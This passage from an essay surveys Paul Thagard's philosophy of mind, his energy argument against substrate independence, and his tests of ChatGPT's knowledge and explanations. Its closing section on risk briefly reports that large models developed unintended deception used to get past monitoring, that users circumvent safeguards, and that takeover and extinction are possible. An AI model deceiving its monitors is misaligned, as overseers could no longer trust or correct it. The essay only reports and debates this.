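To find out who did the biting in the first sentence, one undoes the agent binding by moving the numbers one place back to the left. This gives (0, 2, −2, 0), which isn't exactly "dog", because traces of "person" remain. One then compares the result with every known word by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products, and chooses the word with the highest score.

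| Sentence | Vector | Scores for the biter | Scores for the bitten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog bites person | (0, 0, 2, −2) | dog 4, person −4 | dog 0, person 4 |
| Person bites dog | (−2, 0, 0, 2) | dog 0, person 4 | dog 4, person −4 |

Working models use vectors with hundreds of numbers, since long random vectors are rarely similar by chance. Recovery is still approximate and gets worse as more pairs are added to the sum. The sentence vector is the same length as a word vector, so a model can bind it into a larger structure, such as "the reporter said that the dog bit the person".

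Around 2009 Eliasmith worked out how groups of neurons could do this while keeping some of the sensory information that Plate's vectors lacked. He called these patterns semantic pointers. The pointer for "cat" compresses information about how a cat looks, sounds and feels, and the brain can partly unpack it when it needs the detail. Thagard considered Eliasmith's theory the first plausible account of how brains manage the full complexity of human thought.

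In 2012 Eliasmith and colleagues described in *Science* a simulation with 2.5 million artificial neurons. It used semantic pointers to recognise digits, remember lists and write answers with a simulated arm. This is good evidence that the method works, but much weaker evidence that real neurons bind ideas by convolution.

### Emotion and consciousness

Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether an emotion is mainly a bodily reaction or mainly a judgement about how things are going. Thagard holds that it is both. When a dog runs at you, your brain represents the dog, your racing heart, and the threat to your goal of staying unhurt. Fear is the semantic pointer that binds these three representations. In the interview with Marshall, Thagard argued that this explains why emotions differ in intensity, why some feel good and others bad, and why they start and stop.

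He also called the theory that emotions are attitudes to propositions "obsolete". The philosopher Martha Nussbaum defends a related theory in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), where she argues that emotions are judgements about what matters to a person's life. She objects to defining emotions partly by bodily feeling, because people with the same emotion feel it in very different ways, and someone can fear death for years without any steady symptom. Thagard's theory can easily account for the variety, since a pointer can bind different bodily signals on different occasions. Long-standing fear is harder to explain. He could call it a disposition, stored in the connections between neurons, to form the pointer when something prompts it, but then much of what we ordinarily call fear would not be an emotion in his sense.

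Thagard (2018), in *Mind, Consciousness, and Free Will*, uses the same ideas to explain consciousness through three mechanisms: neurons fire in patterns that represent the world and the body, the brain binds these patterns into semantic pointers, and the pointers compete for limited attention, with the winners becoming conscious. Seeing a cat differs from hearing a trumpet because the firing patterns differ, and imagining a cat playing the trumpet differs from both because the brain has bound the two together. Thagard considers this an advantage over Stanislas Dehaene's theory, which says that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely but doesn't explain why one broadcast feels different from another.

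Thagard is much harder on the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, whose integrated information theory holds that a system is conscious to the degree that it unifies information, a quantity he calls Φ. Thagard objects that the theory implies a photodiode is slightly conscious, and presumably that a phone is more so, since a phone combines data from a camera, a microphone and a satellite receiver, yet shows no sign of experience. He also objects that nobody can efficiently calculate Φ for more than a few elements, which makes it useless for brains. This complaint is strange because Thagard had helped to prove that finding the most coherent set of beliefs is intractable too, and had responded by looking for good approximations.

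In a dialogue with Tononi, the philosopher Owen Flanagan suggested that integrated information theory has the advantage of not being biologically chauvinistic, since anything with enough Φ would count as conscious. A theory built on neural firing seems to rule out everything without neurons. Thagard replied that an exclusively biological explanation is reasonable for something so far found only in animals, and that he would revise it if robots or aliens gave good evidence of experience.

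A dualist will say that Thagard has explained the differences between experiences but not why there is any experience at all. He replies that "what it is like" is too vague to explain, and that science should answer precise questions, such as why joy is more intense than contentment. This is a sensible research programme, but it leaves the dualist's question unanswered.

### The *Treatise on Mind and Society*

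Thagard applied these theories in his three 2019 volumes, which he says can be read in any order (Thagard, 2021, *Treatise*). *Brain-Mind* applies semantic pointers to perception, concepts, analogy, emotion, consciousness, creativity and the self. In *Mind-Society*, Thagard argues that social change comes from mental and social mechanisms acting on each other. He criticises economists and political scientists for assuming that people choose rationally when many people believe what they want to believe, and he is equally critical of postmodernism in sociology and anthropology. The book's cases include romantic relationships, economic practices, religious customs and international relations, according to 49th Shelf's *Mind-Society*.

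*Natural Philosophy* takes the same approach to knowledge, reality, morality, justice, meaning and the arts. Thagard replaces definitions with what he calls three-analysis, which describes a concept by its standard examples, its typical features and the explanations people use it for. For consciousness, the examples include pain and hearing a sound, the features include awareness and shifts of attention, and the concept helps explain why people groan.

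Across the three books, Thagard defends "multilevel materialism", the view that minds are entirely physical but that genes, inferences and conversations, as well as neurons, affect what people think. He concludes that people lack free will in the traditional sense, because brain mechanisms cause every decision. But he argues that someone who is thinking deliberately can respond to moral reasons and to other people's blame. He calls this "freeish" will and thinks it is enough to justify holding people responsible when doing so improves behaviour.

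The most useful review of *Brain-Mind* is by Rappe. She admired the book's scope and clarity and accepted that it gives a framework for a unified theory of mind, but she found crucial details missing: what sets the threshold for consciousness, how attention selects a pointer, and how the brain copes with the huge number of features that might be relevant to one concept. She argued that the account isn't a falsifiable theory until these details are filled in, and noted that Thagard concedes this in his last chapter. She also pointed out that predictive processing, the popular theory that the brain constantly predicts its own inputs, has similar limits. Reviewing *Natural Philosophy* in *Choice*, H. Storl described the answers that three-analysis yields as hypotheses consistent with Thagard's scientific realism. That description is fair, so readers who reject the realism have less reason to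 accept the answers.

### Thought experiments

Philosophers often test a claim by imagining a case and asking what we would say about it. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the lakes contain XYZ, a liquid that seems exactly like water but isn't H₂O. Most philosophers share his intuition that XYZ isn't water, and Putnam concluded that a word's meaning depends partly on the world outside the speaker's head.

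Thagard accepts thought experiments as a source of hypotheses but not as evidence for them. He argues that intuitions vary with people's backgrounds, and that when philosophers do agree, the cause is more likely their shared training than insight. Even universal agreement would only show which concepts people have now, and scientists have often had to replace such concepts. He adds that XYZ, the imaginary substitute for water in Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, is chemically incoherent. Even heavy water, which differs from ordinary water only in its hydrogen, cannot support life as we know it.

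According to Thagard, Terry Horgan thinks that strong and widely shared intuitions come from competence with a concept, so philosophers can treat them as data and infer the best explanation of them. Thagard has spent his career defending this form of inference. The evidence on how much intuitions vary has also become more favorable to Horgan's view. Joshua Knobe's 2019 review of the experiments found philosophical intuitions surprisingly stable across demographic groups.

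The objection from chemistry does little to weaken Putnam's argument either, since he made the same point with ancient samples of metal that nobody at the time could tell from gold. Thagard's stronger objection is that intuitions reveal only our present concepts. This is a serious problem when asking what a mind is, but much less so when asking what a word means, because the way people use the word is then part of what a philosopher is trying to explain.

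### Energy and substrate independence

Late in 2019, Thagard heard Eliasmith lecture on the energy efficiency of brain-like computers and the biologist Mary O'Connor lecture on how organisms use energy to gather information. He had never considered how energy might be relevant to the philosophy of mind. He soon developed an argument against substrate independence, the view that a mind depends on the pattern of its processing and not on the material that carries it out. The argument appeared in *Philosophy of Science* in 2022.

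Thagard's first premise is that information processing in the real world depends on energy. Neurons need glucose to fire and to maintain their connections, and human ancestors could support bigger brains only once cooking let them get more energy from their food. Defenders of substrate independence often point out that every universal computer can carry out the same computations. He answers that this is a theorem about abstract machines, which have unlimited memory and need no power.

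The second premise is that energy depends on material substrates. Neurons run on glucose and chips on electricity, and the energy they need for similar work can differ enormously. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta cites an estimate of about 17 watts for a human brain and 2 megawatts for a large computing cluster, nearly 120,000 times as much.

Thagard concludes that information processing depends on material substrates, and therefore that substrate independence is false. He uses "depends on" to mean that changes in one thing cause important changes in another. He admits that this relation may not carry over from one step to the next, so the argument isn't strictly deductive. He claims only that substrate independence fails in important real cases.

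He uses the same considerations against David Chalmers, who imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job, without the person noticing any change. Thagard replies that the chips would have to fit inside the skull, match the timing of the remaining neurons and have a source of power. Surgeons first implanted the Jarvik artificial heart in 1982, and decades later artificial hearts were still only temporary replacements.

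In *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?*, a Polish article on whether consciousness is independent of its substrate, Poczobut (2024) finds the argument important but inconclusive. The two defenders of substrate independence he discusses, Chalmers and the physicist Max Tegmark, would agree that computation needs energy and that some materials can't supply it in the right way. They claim only that more than one material can. Poczobut adds that energy is necessary for consciousness but doesn't explain what consciousness is, and that it comes in several forms that different systems can use. He also quotes a passage in which Chalmers anticipates the difficulty. Chalmers's principle is that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious brain would have the same experiences. If silicon can't achieve that organisation, the principle still holds but doesn't apply to silicon.

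I multiply seven by eight on an abacus or a phone and get 56 both times, though the energy costs differ.

Two systems can perform the same calculation even if one uses more energy. Thagard's evidence shows that a system's material affects how fast it can think and how much energy it needs, and so which minds people could build. But it doesn't show that needing more energy would stop a copy of a mind from being a mind.

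Chirimuuta credits Thagard with the approach and recasts it as a claim about feasibility. She defines a system as practically medium independent if some formal description accounts for everything it is known to do, and if people could feasibly implement that description in a fundamentally different material. She argues that brains probably don't meet this definition. Suppose you signal with your forearm, using only "up" and "down". You send one bit, and almost any object could replace the arm. You could send far more by using every angle, but the code would then depend on how arms move. Brains evolved with limited resources, so evolution presumably exploited whatever chemistry living cells already had. A copy in another material would have to reproduce that chemistry, which would take a lot of resources.

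This is a better argument than Thagard's because the conclusion matches the evidence. It also survives an objection by the philosopher Zoe Drayson, who holds that computation is by definition the implementation of a formal system and so never inherently depends on a particular material. Chirimuuta can accept that definition and still question whether implementing the same system in another material would take too much energy to be feasible. But her argument depends on how much chemical detail matters to thinking, which she acknowledges is an open question in neuroscience. And evolution's need to save energy doesn't prove that engineers, who can draw on a power station, must save it too.

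*Life as Plasmas* (2026) accepts Thagard's argument but combines it with the claim that life needs a continuous flow of energy, but not necessarily carbon chemistry. If that is right, a mind could depend heavily on energy and still arise in a material very unlike a brain.

### Three later books

*Balance* (2022) began with an attack of vertigo that Thagard suffered in 2016. He explains how the brain combines signals from the eyes, inner ears and body to keep a person upright, and how failures of this process cause dizziness, nausea and falls. In the second half, he classifies metaphors such as work-life balance and a balanced diet as strong, weak, bogus or toxic.

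*Falsehoods Fly* (2024) grew out of his work on energy, which had led him to ask what information is. He listed eight mechanisms, including collecting, storing, evaluating and sending information, and came to see misinformation as the result of breakdowns in these mechanisms, much as disease results from breakdowns in the body. He applies the idea to COVID-19, climate change, conspiracy theories, inequality and the Russia-Ukraine war.

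In *Dreams, Jokes, and Songs* (2025), Thagard returns to the subject of consciousness and includes coherence, his oldest theme, in his account alongside representation and binding. He wants one theory to cover outer perceptions, inner sensations, emotions and abstract thoughts, including experiences that mix them. A song, for instance, can combine sound, bodily feeling, emotion and words.

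## Judging machine intelligence, in 2021 and again after ChatGPT

In *Bots and Beasts* (2021), Thagard used his account of the human mind to create report cards for computers and animals. Each card has twenty criteria drawn from human intelligence. Twelve are features, or things an intelligent being does, such as solving problems, learning, making decisions and creating. The other eight are the mental mechanisms behind these abilities: images, concepts, rules, analogies, emotions, language, intentional action and consciousness. Thagard wanted a broader measure than IQ, which he thinks captures only a narrow verbal and mathematical part of intelligence.

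A driverless car does fairly well on some of the features. Thagard told Marshall that it solves problems when it finds its way around a city, and that it can learn from experience to do this better. It does badly on the mechanisms, as did all the leading AI systems he assessed. A chimpanzee also solves problems, including social ones, and uses tools to get food. Thagard credits the chimpanzee, but not the car, with consciousness.

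That credit rests on an inference to the best explanation. Pain is the best explanation of why people groan when they are hurt. Birds and mammals behave similarly and have brain mechanisms like those of humans, so Thagard concludes that they are conscious too. Bacteria don't behave this way and have no neurons. He told Marshall that fish were a harder case because their brains are so limited, although some of their behaviour suggests pain. In the book he dates the beginning of consciousness to animals such as fish, whose brains were large enough to combine thoughts.

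He concluded that no machine or animal came close to people. He attributed much of the difference to recursion, the ability to have thoughts about thoughts about thoughts, which he considers necessary for language. He also predicted that closing the gaps in AI would probably take centuries rather than decades.

Shea (2022) reviewed the book in *Teaching Philosophy* and praised its clear, succinct explanations. One worry about the method is that a human yardstick favours whatever thinks the way people do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes a relevant argument, though it isn't aimed at Thagard. The argument is that we judge one another's intelligence by behaviour, conversation and problem solving, without looking inside anyone's head, so we shouldn't demand more of machines. On this view, a program that made good decisions without emotions would not be judged less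 intelligent for lacking them. Thagard could cite Damasio's patients and answer that a machine without emotions would probably decide badly. That is a prediction about performance, and a much better machine to test it on became available within about a year.

### The forecast reversed

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, thirteen months after the book came out. In *AI Boom or Doom?*, the January 2026 manuscript of his next book, Thagard (2026) writes of his forecast of centuries, "I have never been so wrong so fast." The next book was called "Doom or Boom?" in his *Notes for Chapter 1* (2025), and MIT Press now lists it as *Boom or Doom?* (2027), due on 16 February 2027.

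Thagard revised his low grade for language first. He writes in the manuscript that the original ChatGPT was the first program he had seen convincingly pass the Turing test, in which people must guess whether they are talking to a person or a computer. He now thinks ChatGPT writes better poems and short stories than most people, which makes his old judgement about creativity hard to keep. ChatGPT also takes in and produces pictures, and can analyse a concept by giving good examples and typical features. He still holds that current models have no emotions or consciousness. They also lack sense organs, and a chatbot without a robot body can describe a physical action but not perform it.

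The yardstick probably contributed to the mistake. *Bots and Beasts* offered its list of AI's shortcomings as a blueprint for research, as though engineers would have to supply the missing human abilities one by one. The companies behind the new models instead trained networks without having to write a theory of analogy or grammar into them. These networks turn each word, or part of a word, into a vector and add numbers that mark its position, so "the cat chases the chipmunk" differs from "the chipmunk chases the cat". A step called attention then scores how much each word should contribute to the interpretation of every other word. During training, the network makes predictions, and each error leads to small adjustments in its weights, of which GPT-4 had more than a trillion.

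### What a chatbot knows

Thagard also argues that AI models know things. He thinks the traditional philosophical definition of knowledge as justified true belief is both too broad and too narrow. Suppose you see a blue car parked on your street, and while you aren't looking, a different blue car takes its place. You still have a justified true belief that there is a blue car on your street, but many people would say that you don't know it. The definition also leaves out knowing how milk tastes and knowing how to milk a cow, since neither is a belief that a sentence could fully express.

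He replaces the definition with the three-analysis of knowledge from *Natural Philosophy*. The table lists its examples, features and explanatory role, and how ChatGPT does on each in the manuscript.

| Part of the concept | ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Example: everyday, scientific and mathematical facts | Plenty, judging by its answers |
| Example: perceptions, such as the taste of milk | None without sense organs |
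| Example: knowing how to do something | Verbal instructions only |
| Feature: mental representations | Yes, in its vectors, trained network and outputs |
| Feature: approximate match with the world | Yes, to a degree |
| Feature: justification by reliable perception and coherence | Disputed, because of its errors |
| Feature: learning from others | Somewhat, through training texts and human feedback |
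| Role: explains success in dealing with the world | Explains why its answers are so often good |

None of these is a strict requirement, so ChatGPT can lack several and still count as "somewhat capable of knowledge", in the manuscript's words. A graded answer is more sensible than a simple yes or no. It also makes the conclusion easier to reach, because a critic who thinks perception is essential has to argue against the whole method.

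One such critic is John Searle, who argued that computers manipulate symbols without understanding what the symbols are about. Thagard replies that much human knowledge is second-hand too. He has never been to India but understands the Taj Mahal pretty well from reading about it. The comparison is limited because Thagard has seen other buildings and other white stone, while a chatbot trained only on text has seen nothing. Thagard accepts that contact with the world matters, and expects cameras and robots to give machines more of it.

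Errors are a bigger problem for his argument. Alvin Goldman, whose seminar Thagard attended in 1978, held that knowledge comes from processes that yield a good ratio of truths to falsehoods. Thagard takes up this view, but Goldman never said how good the ratio must be. Thagard considers a 3% error rate pretty good and 20% too unreliable, and the estimates he cites for ChatGPT run from about 3% to 20%. In his own experience, the models improved. GPT-3.5 identified him as a guitarist in a band called Rattlesnake Choir. GPT-4 summarised his philosophy well but invented a pet dog that had influenced it. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that there was no published record of a pet.

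An average error rate also doesn't show how well a model can identify questions it is likely to get wrong. When Thagard asked Grok 3, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, about its errors, it estimated a rate near zero for simple factual questions but as high as 20–30% for complex or ambiguous ones. He wishes people were as aware of their limitations, though a model's estimate of its errors may be wrong. He adds that further progress may require training models to admit uncertainty instead of guessing.

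Thagard suspects that models get so much right because training produces something like the constraints in his theory of explanatory coherence. A stray document naming Toronto as Canada's capital would then be outweighed by the many that name Ottawa. He presents this as a project for someone to carry out. His example gives the idea little support, because a simple majority vote would also pick Ottawa. A better test would be a case where most documents repeat an error but the correct claim explains the evidence better.

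He also sees a new puzzle about justification. ChatGPT can recite the proof that there is no largest integer, but its answer comes from everything in its training, so the proof may not be the reason for the answer. In mathematics, a computer proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof, whoever or whatever wrote it, so people can rely on the proof without knowing anything about the model's weights. No comparable checker exists for claims about the causes of global warming, and there Thagard suggests that we evaluate the reasons the model gives.

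### Testing ChatGPT's explanations

Thagard had spent his career studying how people form and choose explanations, and he tested ChatGPT on the same ability. *Can ChatGPT Make Explanatory Inferences?* (Thagard, 2024) proposed benchmarks for both creating and evaluating hypotheses. He concluded that ChatGPT makes creative and evaluative inferences in many domains, although only with words and pictures. He revised the paper in September 2024, and Springer published it in 2025 in a volume honouring the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani.

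The tests he recounts in the manuscript mostly used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, with GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini for comparison. Several are replies to particular critics. In 2023, Noam Chomsky and two colleagues wrote in the *New York Times* that such programs can describe and predict but cannot explain, because explaining requires thinking about what would have happened otherwise. Their example was an apple that falls when you open your hand. Thagard asked GPT-4 what would have happened if the hand had stayed closed, and what would happen if the hand opened in a world without gravity. It answered both correctly and gave reasons. His son, an engineer, gave comparable answers to the same questions. This is a good reply to the claim that the program can't handle such questions at all, though Chomsky could still say that it was repeating physics textbooks.

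Thagard was more careful about that possibility when he tried a test used by the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues. They had found that LaMDA, an earlier Google model, failed a task that small children can do. A machine lights up or plays music when certain objects touch it, and the child has to work out which objects are "blickets". Thagard changed the word to "gooble" so that ChatGPT couldn't look up the answer. ChatGPT correctly inferred that setting off the machine mattered and that shape and colour did not. He blames the earlier failure on an obsolete model, which is plausible, but he kept the structure of a published experiment, so ChatGPT may still have drawn on descriptions of it.

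The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a harder test, in which a math problem includes irrelevant details. In one example, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The small ones still count, so the answer is 190. Researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems included such details. Newer models may well do better, but the result shows why one reworded question isn't enough to tell whether a model is reasoning.

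ChatGPT also picked the best theory in more than twenty domains. For example, it chose human energy consumption over random fluctuation as the explanation of global warming. It may well have recalled that answer rather than reasoned its way to it, because climate scientists had already published the same conclusion. A stronger test would use a dispute that arose after the model's training, or use invented evidence whose best explanation nobody had written down.

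Thagard also asked ChatGPT how it evaluates theories, and it replied that it used neither Bayesian inference nor explanatory coherence. The reply is weak evidence about what happens inside the network, because a model can describe its reasoning fluently without any access to the process. ChatGPT's success therefore supports neither the coherence theory, which Thagard prefers, nor the Bayesian alternative.

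In many of these tests, Thagard wrote the questions and judged the answers himself. When he asked Grok 3 how many elephants would fit in an Olympic pool, he counted the reply as good because it seemed sound to him. His judgement is useful because he is an expert on explanation, but he is also defending a thesis. *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) describes a stricter test, in which models chose the more likely of two explanations, such as why a woman who left a window open came home to a mess. The best model scored 68.9% and people scored 91.4%. Those models are now very old, but anyone can repeat this kind of test on a new model and compare the scores.

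A multiple-choice test supplies the hypotheses, so it can't measure whether a model would have thought of them. The survey *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026) finds that researchers still have no widely adopted framework for defining or measuring abduction, and that existing benchmarks don't adequately separate forming hypotheses from selecting them. Thagard's attention to both is the best feature of his study. The study would be more convincing if several people had marked the answers without knowing whether a person or a program wrote them.

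### Consciousness

By the time of the manuscript, Thagard was judging a model's knowledge largely by what it could do, but he didn't judge consciousness this way. He says that current models aren't conscious but can still know things, since people also use most of their knowledge unconsciously. His theory of consciousness and his energy argument give him reasons to doubt that a chatbot's fluent talk about feelings is evidence of feeling. So does his 2021 procedure for attributing minds to animals, in which he looked for similar mechanisms as well as similar behaviour.

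Thagard leaves open whether later models might become conscious, and regards machines that could claim human rights on that basis as a remote prospect. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *AI & Consciousness*, is less confident, arguing that AI consciousness may be impossible in the near term but isn't obviously so, and that no one, including the experts, knows. Thagard's denial is only as secure as his theory that consciousness depends on particular brain mechanisms, and a supporter of a rival theory could reach a different answer about the same machine.

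### Risk and regulation

In the manuscript, Thagard describes himself as neither a "doomer", who thinks AI will inevitably destroy humanity, nor a "boomer", who thinks it is overwhelmingly beneficial. He calls the idea of machines enslaving people far-fetched, and extinction an even more extreme possibility. But he writes that his own experiments and other people's tests have convinced him that AI is becoming capable of great harm.

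Thagard connects the more likely harms of AI to the psychological needs he thinks make a life go well. Automation can take away work that gives people a sense of competence. Artificial girlfriends can draw lonely people further from human company, and disinformation and autonomous weapons threaten freedom. The worst outcomes he considers plausible are environmental damage from the energy AI consumes and a nuclear war that starts when AI systems in rival countries miscalculate. He also expects large benefits in medicine and education, and uses ChatGPT and Grok as research assistants.

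Thagard considers regulation urgent and would not leave safety to the companies. In March 2023, more than 33,000 people signed an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training powerful systems, but the companies carried on. Developers add safeguards, but users soon find ways round them. In July 2025, Grok posted a pro-Hitler diatribe on X. Thagard wants national laws and international agreements, perhaps through the United Nations, to limit military uses of AI. The libertarian objection that governments have no business restricting what people do with a model has little force against an agreement to keep AI from starting a nuclear war.

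People who rate the risk higher would question his claim that the outcome is still under human control. Greenberg (2025), in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, discusses with Nate Soares the idea that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, so training may produce "alien drives" that nobody chose. Thagard's manuscript supports part of this idea, since he reports that large models have developed a capacity for deception that their designers did not intend, and that some can use it to get past monitoring. If training can produce unintended abilities, it might also produce unintended goals. Rules about how people use a finished system would then come too late, and governments would have to control which systems companies train.

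Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) adds that preparing society for AI is pointless if nobody survives. Even a modest chance of extinction therefore deserves serious attention, so Thagard would need to say how unlikely he thinks it is, not just call it far-fetched. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* says experts are too divided to settle whether superintelligence would kill everyone, but agrees that psychological factors are driving researchers, executives and governments to pursue it recklessly.

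The best objection is that AI's abilities are too uneven for anything like a takeover. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, says the whole approach is fundamentally flawed because it can't capture a toddler's common sense. Thagard answers that Marcus is right about particular failures but generalises too far from them, and says he wouldn't be surprised if models matched people's common sense within a few years. AI models' progress in mathematics supports him against the claim that these systems can't reason. Their unevenness is still a reason to doubt that a model could run the world, but Thagard already doubts that. It is less reassuring about his nuclear case, where an unreliable system would be more dangerous than a reliable one.
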